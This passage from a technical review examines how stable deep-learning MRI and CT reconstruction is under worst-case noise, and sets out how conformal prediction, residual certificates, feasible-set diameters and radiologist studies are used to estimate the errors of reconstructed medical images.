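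All the methods had much larger errors with worst-case noise than with random noise. On the ellipses, switching from random to worst-case noise raised the error of total variation from 5.5% to 20.7% and that of the iterative network from 2.5% to 19.0%. These increases are similar in percentage points, about 15 and 16, and Genzel and colleagues call the gap comparable for all methods. But the error became 3.8 times as large for total variation and 7.6 times as large for the network.

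These numbers also give a lower limit on the constant C in any error bound. For total variation on the ellipses, an average error of 20.7% from 8% noise means that C must be at least 2.6 for some of the test images. The proof for ℓ1-minimization gave a constant of 8.47 in the earlier example with δ = 0.2. So even for a classical method, the search and the proof can leave a wide range for the true value of C.

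The knee results are harder to interpret because the errors are already large without noise. The iterative network's error rose from 7.1% to 9.2%, but its output may have changed by more than this 2.1-point difference. If the change caused by the noise was perpendicular to the existing error, its length was about √(9.2² − 7.1²) = 5.9% of the image, more than twice the noise level. The same calculation for total variation gives 9.9%.

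The search also took fewer steps for total variation in most settings. On piecewise constant signals, it took 30 steps per starting point for total variation and 300 for the networks. On the Fourier data of ellipses, it took 250 and 1,000. On the knee images, it took 250 for both. A longer search could only have raised the errors found for total variation, so this imbalance does not favour the networks. The comparison would still be wrong if the search had missed much worse noise for the networks, and no number of steps can rule that out.

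### What the noise looks like to other methods

Total variation lost resolution and produced flat patches and isolated bright points, whereas the networks kept the images sharp. When reconstructing ellipses from Fourier data, the networks made almost no visible errors up to 3% noise but produced extra ellipses at 8%. In the knee images, they produced small vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint, while the central region barely changed.

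Genzel and colleagues checked whether the network's instability had caused the false ellipses by reconstructing the same perturbed data with total variation, which produced the same ellipses. In the CT experiment, the artifacts were already visible in the network's input, which the standard filtered back-projection formula had produced. The researchers concluded that the noise had added real features to the data and that the networks had reconstructed them correctly.

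The accuracy-stability trade-off arises because a method that reconstructs ellipses well must also reconstruct a faint ellipse when the noise equals that ellipse's measurements. But the noise found for total variation did little harm to the networks, so its effect came from a weakness of total variation.

Total variation and a Tiramisu network were both less robust when the sampling pattern changed. The knee experiments used radial lines, whereas the fastMRI challenge skips parallel lines of k-space. With the challenge pattern, worst-case noise caused line-shaped artifacts for both methods, even though the scan measured 23% of the coefficients instead of 17%. Features that run parallel to these lines lie closer to the null space of A, so small noise can hide them or create false ones.

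Noise can also cause errors in software that analyzes a reconstruction, even when the reconstruction itself is stable. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to each reconstruction method and searched for noise that changed the label. At high enough noise levels, the search almost always succeeded, including with total variation, although the reconstructed digits they show were still easy to recognize.

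### Training without noise

Genzel and colleagues did find severe instabilities in networks trained without random noise in the measurements. They trained the iterative network for digits both with and without this noise, and the error of the version trained without it rose abruptly at about 15% worst-case noise. In the CT setting, a U-net trained without noise amplified barely visible distortions in its input when the worst-case noise was only 1%. These results are some evidence that the search would also have found severe instabilities in the other networks if they had existed.

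They relate the failure to what researchers who study inverse problems call an inverse crime, which means testing a method on simulated data that fit its model exactly. Such tests can make an unstable method look excellent. A network trained on exact data can likewise learn a rule that is accurate on clean measurements but unstable on noisy ones.

Real scans can also have this problem. In MRI, the target image and the network's input usually come from the same noisy scan, so the input fits the target exactly, and the noise e in the model y = Ax + e is zero for every training pair.

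The remedy is jittering, which means adding fresh random noise during training. Genzel and colleagues varied the noise level because they planned to test the networks at many levels. In their experiments, jittering was enough to make the networks about as robust as total variation.

### Why the two studies disagree

Genzel and colleagues and Antun and colleagues asked different questions of different networks.

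| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Six existing designs | More than 25, trained for the study |
| Perturbation | Usually added to the image, with a penalty on its size | Added to the measurements, with a fixed limit on its length |
| Classical method | Received the noise found for the network | Faced its own search |
| Training noise | Varied by network | Added in nearly all cases |
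| Results | Mainly images | Average errors at each noise level |

In single-coil MRI, it matters little whether the perturbation is added to the image or to the measurements. If the rows of A are orthonormal, any noise vector e equals Ar for some image perturbation r with the same norm. In CT the two models differ, because A weakens some image details much more than others and some noise vectors do not equal Ar for any r.

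The choice of baseline matters more. Noise tailored to a network shows that the network has a weakness, but ranking methods fairly requires a separate search for the worst-case noise for each method. Genzel and colleagues' design is clearly better in this respect, though it does not contradict Antun and colleagues' finding of artifacts in particular networks.

Missing training noise is only part of the explanation. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks Antun and colleagues tested had trained without noise, but Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP was trained on brain images with white noise added to the Fourier samples. AUTOMAP was still highly unstable, whereas similar fully learned networks were robust in Genzel and colleagues' later study. The amount of training noise or the details of the design may account for this difference, but neither study isolates the cause.

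Genzel and colleagues state the limits of their results. They tested networks that map measurements directly to an image, and left out generative models and learned regularizers. They have no proof that their search found the worst noise. They also measured errors mainly by Euclidean length, which can be small even when a small lesion is missing from the image.

### Sparse and untrained methods

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) searched separately for the worst-case noise for each of four methods for multi-coil MRI with four-fold acceleration. Two were trained networks, a U-net and the unrolled network VarNet, which was then the state of the art on fastMRI. The third was ℓ1-minimization with wavelets, and the fourth was ConvDecoder, a convolutional network that is not trained on example images. For each scan, ConvDecoder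 starts from random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements, relying on the tendency of such networks to produce natural-looking images.

For the last two methods they avoided unrolling by searching for the image and the noise together. For ℓ1-minimization, they minimize

½‖Ax − (Ax₀ + e)‖₂² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x₀‖₂²

over both x and e, where H is the wavelet transform. The first two terms ask for an image that the method would accept, and the last rewards distance from the true one. They then discard the image x, keep the noise e, and run the ordinary reconstruction on the perturbed data to see how much damage it does.

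On ten knee images, with the norm of the noise up to 8% of the norm of the data, all four methods were sensitive to noise tailored to them. Noise found for the U-net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1-minimization, and noise found for ℓ1-minimization had a mild effect on the U-net. This explains why Antun and colleagues found a classical method almost unaffected, though it would have failed too if they had searched for its own worst noise.

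In these tests ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-net and ℓ1-minimization, and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results. Each search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case error, and that limit may be close to the true worst case for one method but not for another. The same objection applies to the small differences that Genzel and colleagues found, such as 19.0% against 20.7% on the ellipses.

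In other tests, Darestani and colleagues changed the signals instead of the noise. They trained or tuned the methods on one set of knee scans and tested them on another, then did the same with knees and brains. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, including ℓ1-minimization, whose penalty weight also depends on the data used for tuning. On 22 knee images with marked injuries, VarNet reproduced the injured regions most accurately and ℓ1-minimization least accurately. The bound covers a range of signals, which a noise search does not test. These experiments test part of that range, but they include only typical changes and a few injuries.

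### What is proved about jittering

Adversarial training, which trains directly against worst-case noise, is slow. Each training step first runs the search and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error it found, so the computation grows with the number of search steps. Jittering needs hardly more computation than ordinary training, and Krainovic and colleagues studied when it can achieve the same result as adversarial training.

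The robust risk measures robustness as the average, over signals and random noise, of the largest squared error that an additional noise vector of length at most η can cause. It combines two of the quantifiers that earlier sections treated separately, since it covers the worst additional noise but only for typical signals.

Their theorem is about denoising, where A is the identity. The signals are random vectors in a d-dimensional subspace, and we can scale them to have an average squared length of 1. Let s² be the average squared length of the random noise within the subspace. As d grows, the symmetric linear map with the smallest robust risk projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

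α = (1 − ηs/√(1 + s² − η²))/(1 + s²)

for η < 1. Jittering leads to a map of the same form. If the added noise has average squared length t² within the subspace, the map with the smallest average error uses α = 1/(1 + s² + t²). One can therefore choose t so that the two maps agree, and ordinary training with that much added noise gives the optimal robust map.

In this simple case, the trade-off between accuracy and stability can be computed exactly. For s = 0.2 and η = 0.3, the optimal factor is 0.902, which corresponds to jittering noise of length t = 0.26. Without jittering, the factor would be 0.962. Jittering modestly reduces the square root of the robust risk, from 0.485 to 0.476, but raises the average squared error without worst-case noise from 0.0385 to 0.0421.

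For a general A, Krainovic and colleagues have only a conjectured formula for the best linear map. If A stretches all directions in the subspace equally, jittering still gives that map. Otherwise jittering usually falls short of it, because directions that A weakens by different amounts need different protection, and jittering adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. The gap was small in their simulations.

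They then trained U-nets for denoising, deblurring and four-fold accelerated single-coil MRI. Normally trained networks were fairly robust for denoising and more sensitive for the other two tasks. Jittering was as effective as adversarial training for denoising. It also helped for deblurring and MRI, but adversarial training achieved a lower robust risk on those tasks. Jittering also tended to produce smoother images, which can lose fine detail.

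The theorem covers linear maps and an average over signals, so it gives no robust-recovery bound for a U-net trained with noise. The experimental evidence on jittering is mixed. Krainovic and colleagues cite a deblurring network that was trained with a constant noise level but remained sensitive to perturbations limited at each pixel rather than in total length.

### Diffusion models and recent networks

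Later tests confirm that reconstruction networks are sensitive to worst-case noise, and one finds the same sensitivity in diffusion models. These tests do not show whether diffusion models or transformers are as robust as total variation, because none of the studies below runs a worst-case search on both one of these models and a classical method.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues tested a diffusion model on brain scans in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024). The model's sampler evaluates the network 2,000 times per image, so computing a gradient through the whole process takes a lot of computation. They instead computed worst-case noise for two supervised networks and gave the perturbed data to the diffusion model. Noise with 1% of the length of the data distorted the grey matter in its reconstruction. Larger perturbations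 caused grainy artifacts that resemble ordinary noise.

This noise was not tailored to the diffusion model, so a direct search might well find worse noise. Han and colleagues suggest that total variation might be more robust, but they did not test this. The noise transferred between quite different learned methods, whereas Darestani and colleagues found that noise designed for a U-net had only a mild effect on ℓ1-minimization.

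In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for noise that adds a chosen false detail. Their target was the network's output with a short white line drawn in the centre. The search penalizes differences from this target where the line should appear, penalizes changes to the image everywhere else, and limits each entry of the noise to 10⁻⁶. They attacked pretrained U-nets and VarNets on fastMRI data. The table compares the average relative change in the zero-filled image with the change in the network's output.

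| Network and data | Zero-filled image | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| U-net, single-coil knee | 1% | 17% |
| U-net, multi-coil knee | 2% | 23% |
| U-net, multi-coil brain | 1% | 76% |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 2% | 42% |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 1% | 10% |

These changes are much larger relative to the noise than those in the tests of Genzel and colleagues. They also go well beyond a short line, and plausible-looking distortions appeared far from the target. Results varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 107 percentage points for the U-net on brain images.

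Buğday and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues and that the field has not reached a consensus. The contradiction is only partial, because Buğday and colleagues did not search for noise that disrupts total-variation reconstruction, and they used existing networks instead of retraining them with jittering. Their results do show that a network can score well on fastMRI and still be severely unstable. Comparing the network's output with a total-variation reconstruction did not reveal the attack, because the usual measures of image quality had almost the same distribution with and without it.

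A large CT benchmark shows how much even random noise can degrade reconstruction after noise-free training. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent implement and tune 26 methods, including diffusion models and a transformer-based unrolled network. One task was to reconstruct simulated breast images from 128 noise-free views. The score is 1 for a perfect image and 0 for one no better than filtered back-projection.

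The best method on clean data, a supervised network that only processes the image, scored 0.89, but it scored 0.00 on test data with mild noise, about 1–2% for the most strongly absorbed rays. A learned method that repeatedly uses the forward operator rose from 0.72 to 0.93, because the score is relative to filtered back-projection, which the noise also degrades. The correlation between the clean and noisy rankings was 0.04, and 0.61 after retraining with matching noise. These results support the warning about inverse crimes for a much wider range of methods, but the noise was random, so they provide little evidence about the worst case.

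A mismatch between the training and test images can also reverse a ranking. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) compares a small plug-and-play denoiser with carefully tuned total variation and finds that the denoiser loses its advantage when trained on the wrong kind of image. Darestani and colleagues had found that rankings mostly stay the same under such changes. The 2026 paper tests larger changes and a different type of method, and it makes no claim about learned methods in general.

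Diffusion models also have trouble with outliers, which are large errors in a few measurements. *Outlier-Robust Diffusion Solvers for Inverse Problems* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the squared misfit with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and reports better results than recent diffusion methods in most tests. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that a sampler can be stable under small measurement errors and still end up far from the correct distribution when the data contain outliers. The classical program with the constraint ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η has a similar weakness, because one very large error requires a large η.

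## Error estimates for test sets and single images

A search for worst-case noise requires the true signal to compare with each output, and that signal is unknown for a new patient's scan. Other methods estimate the error of such a scan from the errors on earlier scans or from the new measurements.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on known cases into a limit for the next case. It needs a calibration set of n scans that the network has not trained on, each with full data, so that one can compute the true error. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, take the smallest limit λ for which the fraction of calibration errors above λ is at most

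α − (1 − α)/n,

where α is the failure rate that the user accepts. The error on the next scan is then at most λ with probability at least 1 − α.

For α = 0.05 and n = 19, this fraction is zero, so λ is the largest of the 19 errors, say 0.06. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 scans is equally likely to have the largest error. The new scan therefore has the largest error with probability 1/20, and its error is at most 0.06 with probability 95%. With 99 scans, λ would be the fifth-largest error. With fewer than 19 scans, no finite limit reaches 95%.

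The argument assumes only that the calibration scans and the new scan are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It makes no further assumptions about the network, the forward operator or the noise.

The error limit is guaranteed to hold, on average, for 95% of new patients, and errors for the other 5% can be any size. If one patient in a hundred has a small tear and the network always removes it from the image, the limit can fail for all of those patients and still hold for 95% overall. The guarantee covers noise only as it occurs in the data, not worst-case noise.

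The 95% is also an average over calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates once and keeps its λ. With 19 calibration scans, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the resulting limit covers fewer than 90% of future patients. More scans reduce this risk, and a variant called risk-controlling prediction sets lets the user choose a maximum for it.

### Quality limits for accelerated knee scans

A single λ gives every patient the same limit. Wen and colleagues also computed limits that adapt to the scan. A generative model draws 32 plausible images for the measurements, and the distances from the network's reconstruction to these images give a first estimate of the reconstruction's error. Calibration adds a correction λ to this estimate. The guarantee holds for any generative model, but a poor one makes the limit looser.

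They tested this on 2,188 slices from the fastMRI knee data, reconstructed with a VarNet. They split the slices at random 10,000 times, each time using 70% for calibration and the rest for testing. With α = 0.05, the adaptive limits held for 95.0% to 95.1% of the test slices at every acceleration from two-fold to sixteen-fold.

Wen and colleagues then simulated a scanner that starts at sixteen-fold acceleration and collects more data until the limit is good enough. They used DISTS, a measure of differences in structure and texture that agreed best with radiologists' ratings in a study of 35 measures. The fixed limit always required two-fold acceleration, whereas the adaptive one allowed 3.97-fold on average. But among the images at which the scanner stopped, the limit held for only 93.2%. The scanner is more likely to stop at images whose limit happens to be too optimistic, and the theorem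 does not cover that selection. When they used peak signal-to-noise ratio instead, the limit held for 95.1%.

The random splits divide slices rather than patients, so slices of the same knee can be in both the calibration and the test set. Coverage could be lower for new patients, who have no slices in the calibration set. In a separate test with one central slice per patient, coverage reached the 90% target on held-out patients.

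Several limits are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. Four separate 95% limits, each on a different quality measure, might all hold for only 80% of patients. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) therefore calibrates the limits jointly and tests this on eight-fold accelerated knee scans.

### Intervals for every pixel

Calibration can also control an average loss, such as the fraction of pixels outside their predicted intervals. Giannakopoulos and colleagues train two more networks that take the reconstructed image and predict how far each true pixel value might lie below or above the reconstructed value. Calibration multiplies all distances by one factor λ, chosen so that the average fraction of pixels outside their intervals, plus a margin for the limited number of calibration images, stays below α.

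The table gives λ and the average correlation between the width of the intervals and the actual error.

| Data | Acceleration | λ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2 | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Brain | 4 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| Brain | 6 | 1.59 | 0.92 |
| Brain | 8 | 1.74 | 0.91 |
| Brain | 10 | 1.87 | 0.90 |
| Knee | 4 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Knee | 6 | 1.68 | 0.82 |

Every factor exceeds 1, so the networks' own intervals were too narrow, more so at higher acceleration. A simpler method, which predicts the size of the error directly, reached a correlation of 0.69 for brains and 0.24 for knees at four-fold acceleration. All these correlations were calculated on smoothed maps. Without smoothing, the correlation for brain images falls from about 0.9 to 0.39.

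The paper reports correlations instead of measured coverage. A wide interval in the right place is useful to a radiologist, but it is not evidence of coverage. The paper also sets α to 90%, presumably meaning 90% coverage, but in its own formula that value would allow 90% of the pixels to lie outside their intervals.

The size of the calibration set also matters. Slices of one patient resemble each other, so the cautious choice is to count each scanned volume as one sample. At 90% confidence, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is then 0.04 for the 689 brain volumes and 0.15 for the 50 knee volumes. The knee margin alone would exceed a 10% limit, so no λ could satisfy the rule.

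Even with valid coverage, 10% of the pixels in a 320 by 320 image, or 10,240 pixels, can fall outside their intervals, and a lesion may occupy only a few dozen. The interval networks also receive only the reconstruction, so if the reconstruction network returns the same healthy knee for a healthy patient and an injured one, both get the same intervals. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong. When they added an artificial bright lesion to brain images, the intervals widened around it. A lesion that the reconstruction network removes completely is a harder case because it leaves no trace in the reconstruction.

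### A new scanner or a different population

Exchangeability fails when the new scans differ systematically from the calibration scans. Suppose errors on the old scanner are spread evenly between 0 and 0.06, so a limit of 0.057 covers 95% of them. If a new scanner makes every error 1.5 times as large, the same limit covers only 63%. Users cannot detect this drop in coverage from the output, because the true errors are unknown.

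A change in the mix of patients can lower coverage even if the scanner stays the same. Suppose the limit holds for 97% of patients with common conditions and 57% of those with a rare one. If 5% of patients have the rare condition, overall coverage is 95%. At a specialist clinic where half of them have it, coverage drops to 77%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same effect with classifiers. Coverage met its target on test data from the original source but missed it when the classes appeared in different proportions.

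Wen and colleagues tested a mild shift in MRI data by calibrating on central slices of the knee, aiming for 90% coverage, and testing on slices progressively closer to the edge. Coverage for peak signal-to-noise ratio fell below 90% only beyond the seventh slice from the centre, and coverage for DISTS stayed above 90% throughout. This is encouraging, but all the slices came from the same data set. They recommend calibrating again for a scanner from another manufacturer or with another field strength.

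Some corrections exist for known shifts. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review about brain-network data, recommends giving more weight to the kinds of calibration scans that are more common in the new population, and also calibrating separately for each group of patients. Weighting requires estimating how much more common each kind of scan has become, and it cannot help with kinds that the calibration set lacks. Separate calibration needs at least 19 scans per group for a 95% limit, which is hard to meet for rare diseases.

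Without calibration data from the new source, one can at least look for signs of a shift. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) reconstructs the same object from different subsets of its measurements and compares the results. It tests this on CT measurements of all ten digits, using a generative model trained only on images of the digit 0. Strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar object, but agreement is little evidence that the reconstructions are correct, because a detail in the null space of the full forward operator is also in the null space of every subset, and all the reconstructions can miss it in the same way.

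### A certificate from the residual

The measurements of a single scan can give an error bound if the signal class is stable enough. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, derives such a bound for problems governed by differential equations. For the linear model y = Ax + e it reduces to

‖x̂ − x₀‖₂ ≤ C · (‖Ax̂ − y‖₂ + η)ᵖ.

The general version adds terms for how badly the candidate violates the differential equation and its boundary conditions. The user can compute everything inside the bracket, given a valid noise level.

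The constants C and p, with p between 0 and 1, come from conditional stability, the assumption that any candidate in a stated class lies within C · dᵖ of the true signal if their noise-free measurements are d apart. For p = 1, this is the condition that every robust-recovery bound requires, and the resulting bound is the misfit bound given earlier for generative models, with C = 1/γ.

The bound applies to any network output that belongs to the class. For 1-sparse signals and the three-column matrix, C is 1.62. If a network returns (1, 1, 0) when the truth is (0, 0, 1), the misfit is zero, so for η = 0 the formula gives an error bound of zero, although the actual error is 1.73. The bound is invalid here because (1, 1, 0) is not 1-sparse. Sparsity is easy to check, but no comparable class is known for knee images.

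Katende uses the bound to choose between a learned reconstruction and a classical baseline. The rule returns the learned reconstruction if its bound exceeds the baseline's by at most a chosen tolerance, and returns the baseline otherwise. If both bounds are valid, the error of the selected reconstruction is at most the baseline's bound plus the tolerance.

With zero tolerance, the rule picks the candidate with the smaller residual, because the constants C, p and η are the same for both. In single-coil MRI, a final correction can reduce any network's residual to zero. The rule would then always select the network, even when the network has added a false detail from the null space.

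The main test used 21,000 simulated problems of recovering a source from a physical field. The rule chose the learned candidate 1,235 times, and that candidate was more accurate than the baseline in 1,221 cases and less accurate in 14. The rule also rejected 11,499 candidates that were more accurate than the baseline, about 90% of all such candidates. The numerical bounds used a weight of only 0.05 for the physics residual and added a term for unfinished optimization, so the theorem does not cover them exactly.

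A tomography test used images described by 36 numbers and 420 measurements from a limited range of angles. The rule rejected a candidate with false structure and a 32% error because its bound was 76.9, compared with 6.5 for the baseline. It also rejected a candidate with a 1.9% error, smaller than the baseline's, because its bound was 7.9. Katende made these candidates by perturbing the true solution, not with a trained network. With so few unknowns, no image in the class could contain details in the null space, which don't affect the measurements. Such details are the main difficulty in accelerated MRI.

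### The range of images that fit a scan

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the ambiguity of a given scan instead of assuming stability. It focuses on the diameter D of one feasible set, the largest distance between two signals in the class that could both have produced y. The average kernel size of Gottschling and colleagues, by contrast, averages distances within many such sets.

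If the output x̂ belongs to the class and fits the data to within the noise level, it is in the feasible set, so its error is at most D. Any method's output has an error of at least D/2 for some feasible signal.

Iagaru and colleagues also formally define a hallucination and prove three results about it. Roughly, a map hallucinates a detail z of size t on a signal x if x + z belongs to the class and, for some set of noise vectors, the outputs for x are within t of x + z and at least t from x. For at least one of these noise vectors, the output must include x + z exactly.

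- A map whose outputs always fit the data can hallucinate z only if adding z changes the measurements by at most 2η.
- For t up to half the length of z, a map with realistic outputs that fit the data hallucinates z on x exactly when it reconstructs x + z to within t from the same measurements, and does so perfectly at least once.
- For any t below D/2, such a map hallucinates some detail of size t on some feasible signal, provided that its outputs for y lie within t of each other. A map with one output per scan always meets this last condition.

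The second result replaces a question about an unknown true image with a test of accuracy on a candidate image. It holds because x with one noise vector and x + z with another give the same measurements. The third result follows from the earlier midpoint argument. It guarantees that the output is wrong for at least one feasible signal and one noise vector, but it does not show how often that signal occurs. A related version covers very stable maps, and Iagaru and colleagues infer from it that jittering does not prevent hallucinations.

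### Computing the diameter

The algorithm uses N example signals and the forward model. It marks every example whose noise-free measurements lie within the noise level of y, then computes the largest distance between two marked examples. If the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that reaches every part of the class, this distance converges to D from below as N grows.

The result for any finite collection is therefore a lower limit on D. If the examples belong to the class, half the result is a lower limit on the worst error of any method. The full result is not an upper limit on the error, because the collection may lack an image that would give a larger value. For the same reason, the computation can prove that a scan is ambiguous but not that it is unambiguous.

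For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, converted to single-coil data at eight-fold acceleration. They found no two slices with measurements so similar that they could attribute the difference to noise. They therefore propose a manual test for a particular detail.

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the data.
2. Copy a detail, such as a cyst, from another image into the region in question. To test whether a visible detail is real, copy a plain area over it instead.
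3. Project the change onto the null space of A, add it to the reconstruction and blend the edges.
4. Inspect the result. If it is realistic and has a different medical meaning, the data cannot decide between the two images. If the projection has ruined the detail, the data are informative enough to exclude it.

In this way they added a pineal cyst to a brain image and added or removed blood vessels. A U-Net given the measurements of the altered images reconstructed almost the same pictures as before, without the changes. The projection distorted a larger mass, because much of it lay in the measured frequencies. For the same reason, no method that fits the data could have invented or dropped the mass in its original form.

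They also replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in 2,000 slices and kept 1,686 image pairs after excluding poor matches. The larger of the network's two errors on each pair was usually well above the lower limit, which is half the distance between the images, but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, so two examples do not give an upper limit.

The automatic search did work for satellite images, which were to be sharpened from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. The data set had only 179 image pairs, but cutting them into more than 160,000 small patches produced many with nearly equal low-resolution versions. The errors of a diffusion model were close to the lower limit, so its outputs were near the middle of the feasible sets and therefore blurred. The manual test showed that it is impossible to tell from the coarse image whether certain buildings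 were in good repair, but possible to tell that a group of houses existed, because removing them within the null space left blurred houses behind.

Treating patches separately enlarges the class of images considered, which may then include implausible images that fit the data, such as one with a patch of farmland in the middle of a forest. In the manual test, a person decides what counts as realistic, and a reassuring result applies only to the details that person tried.

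### The spread of posterior samples

A generative model can automate the search for alternative reconstructions by drawing many samples from the same measurements. Researchers often display each pixel's standard deviation across these samples as an uncertainty map. The map shows how much the model's outputs vary, which may be very different from how far they are from the true image.

Suppose 99% of patients with certain measurements have a healthy knee, 1% have a tear, and the two images are 1 apart. Even an exact sampler has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of producing a healthy knee in all 32 samples. The samples then have zero spread, but the error for a patient with the tear is 1. With infinitely many samples, the standard deviation would be 0.1, still only a tenth of that patient's error. If the model has never learned to produce the tear, more samples do not help.

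Iagaru and colleagues found such a case in their satellite experiments. They altered an image in a way that barely changed the measurements, then drew 11 reconstructions from a diffusion model. The reconstructions varied in their details, but none matched the altered image, which was the truth in this test.

Calibration can correct a spread that is too small on average. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) calls the standard deviation a useful heuristic without formal guarantees, and uses conformal prediction to convert it into an interval for a quantity computed from the image. It then uses the interval to decide when the scan can stop. Wen and colleagues likewise correct for imperfect samples by adding λ. The calibrated interval is again valid only on average across patients, so it still gives no guarantee for the patient with the tear.

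### Evaluation by radiologists

Human readers can notice errors that averaging hides in a numerical score. According to Iagaru and colleagues, the report on the 2020 fastMRI challenge described false details even in the highest-ranked submissions. Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite a study in which a VarNet's brain images were judged suitable for general diagnostic use in 100% of cases at four-fold acceleration, 97% at six-fold, 62% at eight-fold and 17% at ten-fold. They also write that evaluations at four-fold acceleration, which found the images interchangeable with full scans for diagnosis, led the US Food and Drug Administration to clear such networks.

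Reconstructed images can be rated good overall and still contain many local errors. Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial Siemens product. According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and equal to or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter. If the percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had both a good or fair rating and a new artifact.

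In two patients, some of these artifacts were bright areas in the temporal lobes that resembled lesions, but other images from the same examination showed no lesions there. The comparison does not isolate the network's effect, because the accelerated scan also collected different data. An artifact might come from the faster acquisition or from patient movement.

A breast MRI study, *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution*, avoids this problem by applying conventional and learned reconstruction to the same raw data. The learned images had less noise, and readers found structures easier to see. Neither result shows that the structures were correct; for example, a network that smooths away a faint lesion also reduces noise. *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients*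 also reports better scores for learned reconstruction on quality and diagnostic confidence in 38 patients, although one reader noted more artifacts.

Detection studies measure something closer to what a patient needs. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers examined scans of 47 patients reconstructed with two learned methods, one of which also increased the resolution. A study of this size can reveal a common problem but cannot rule out a rare one. Even if none of the 47 patients had a dangerous false detail, the true rate could be as high as 6.2% at 95% confidence, assuming future patients resemble those in the study.
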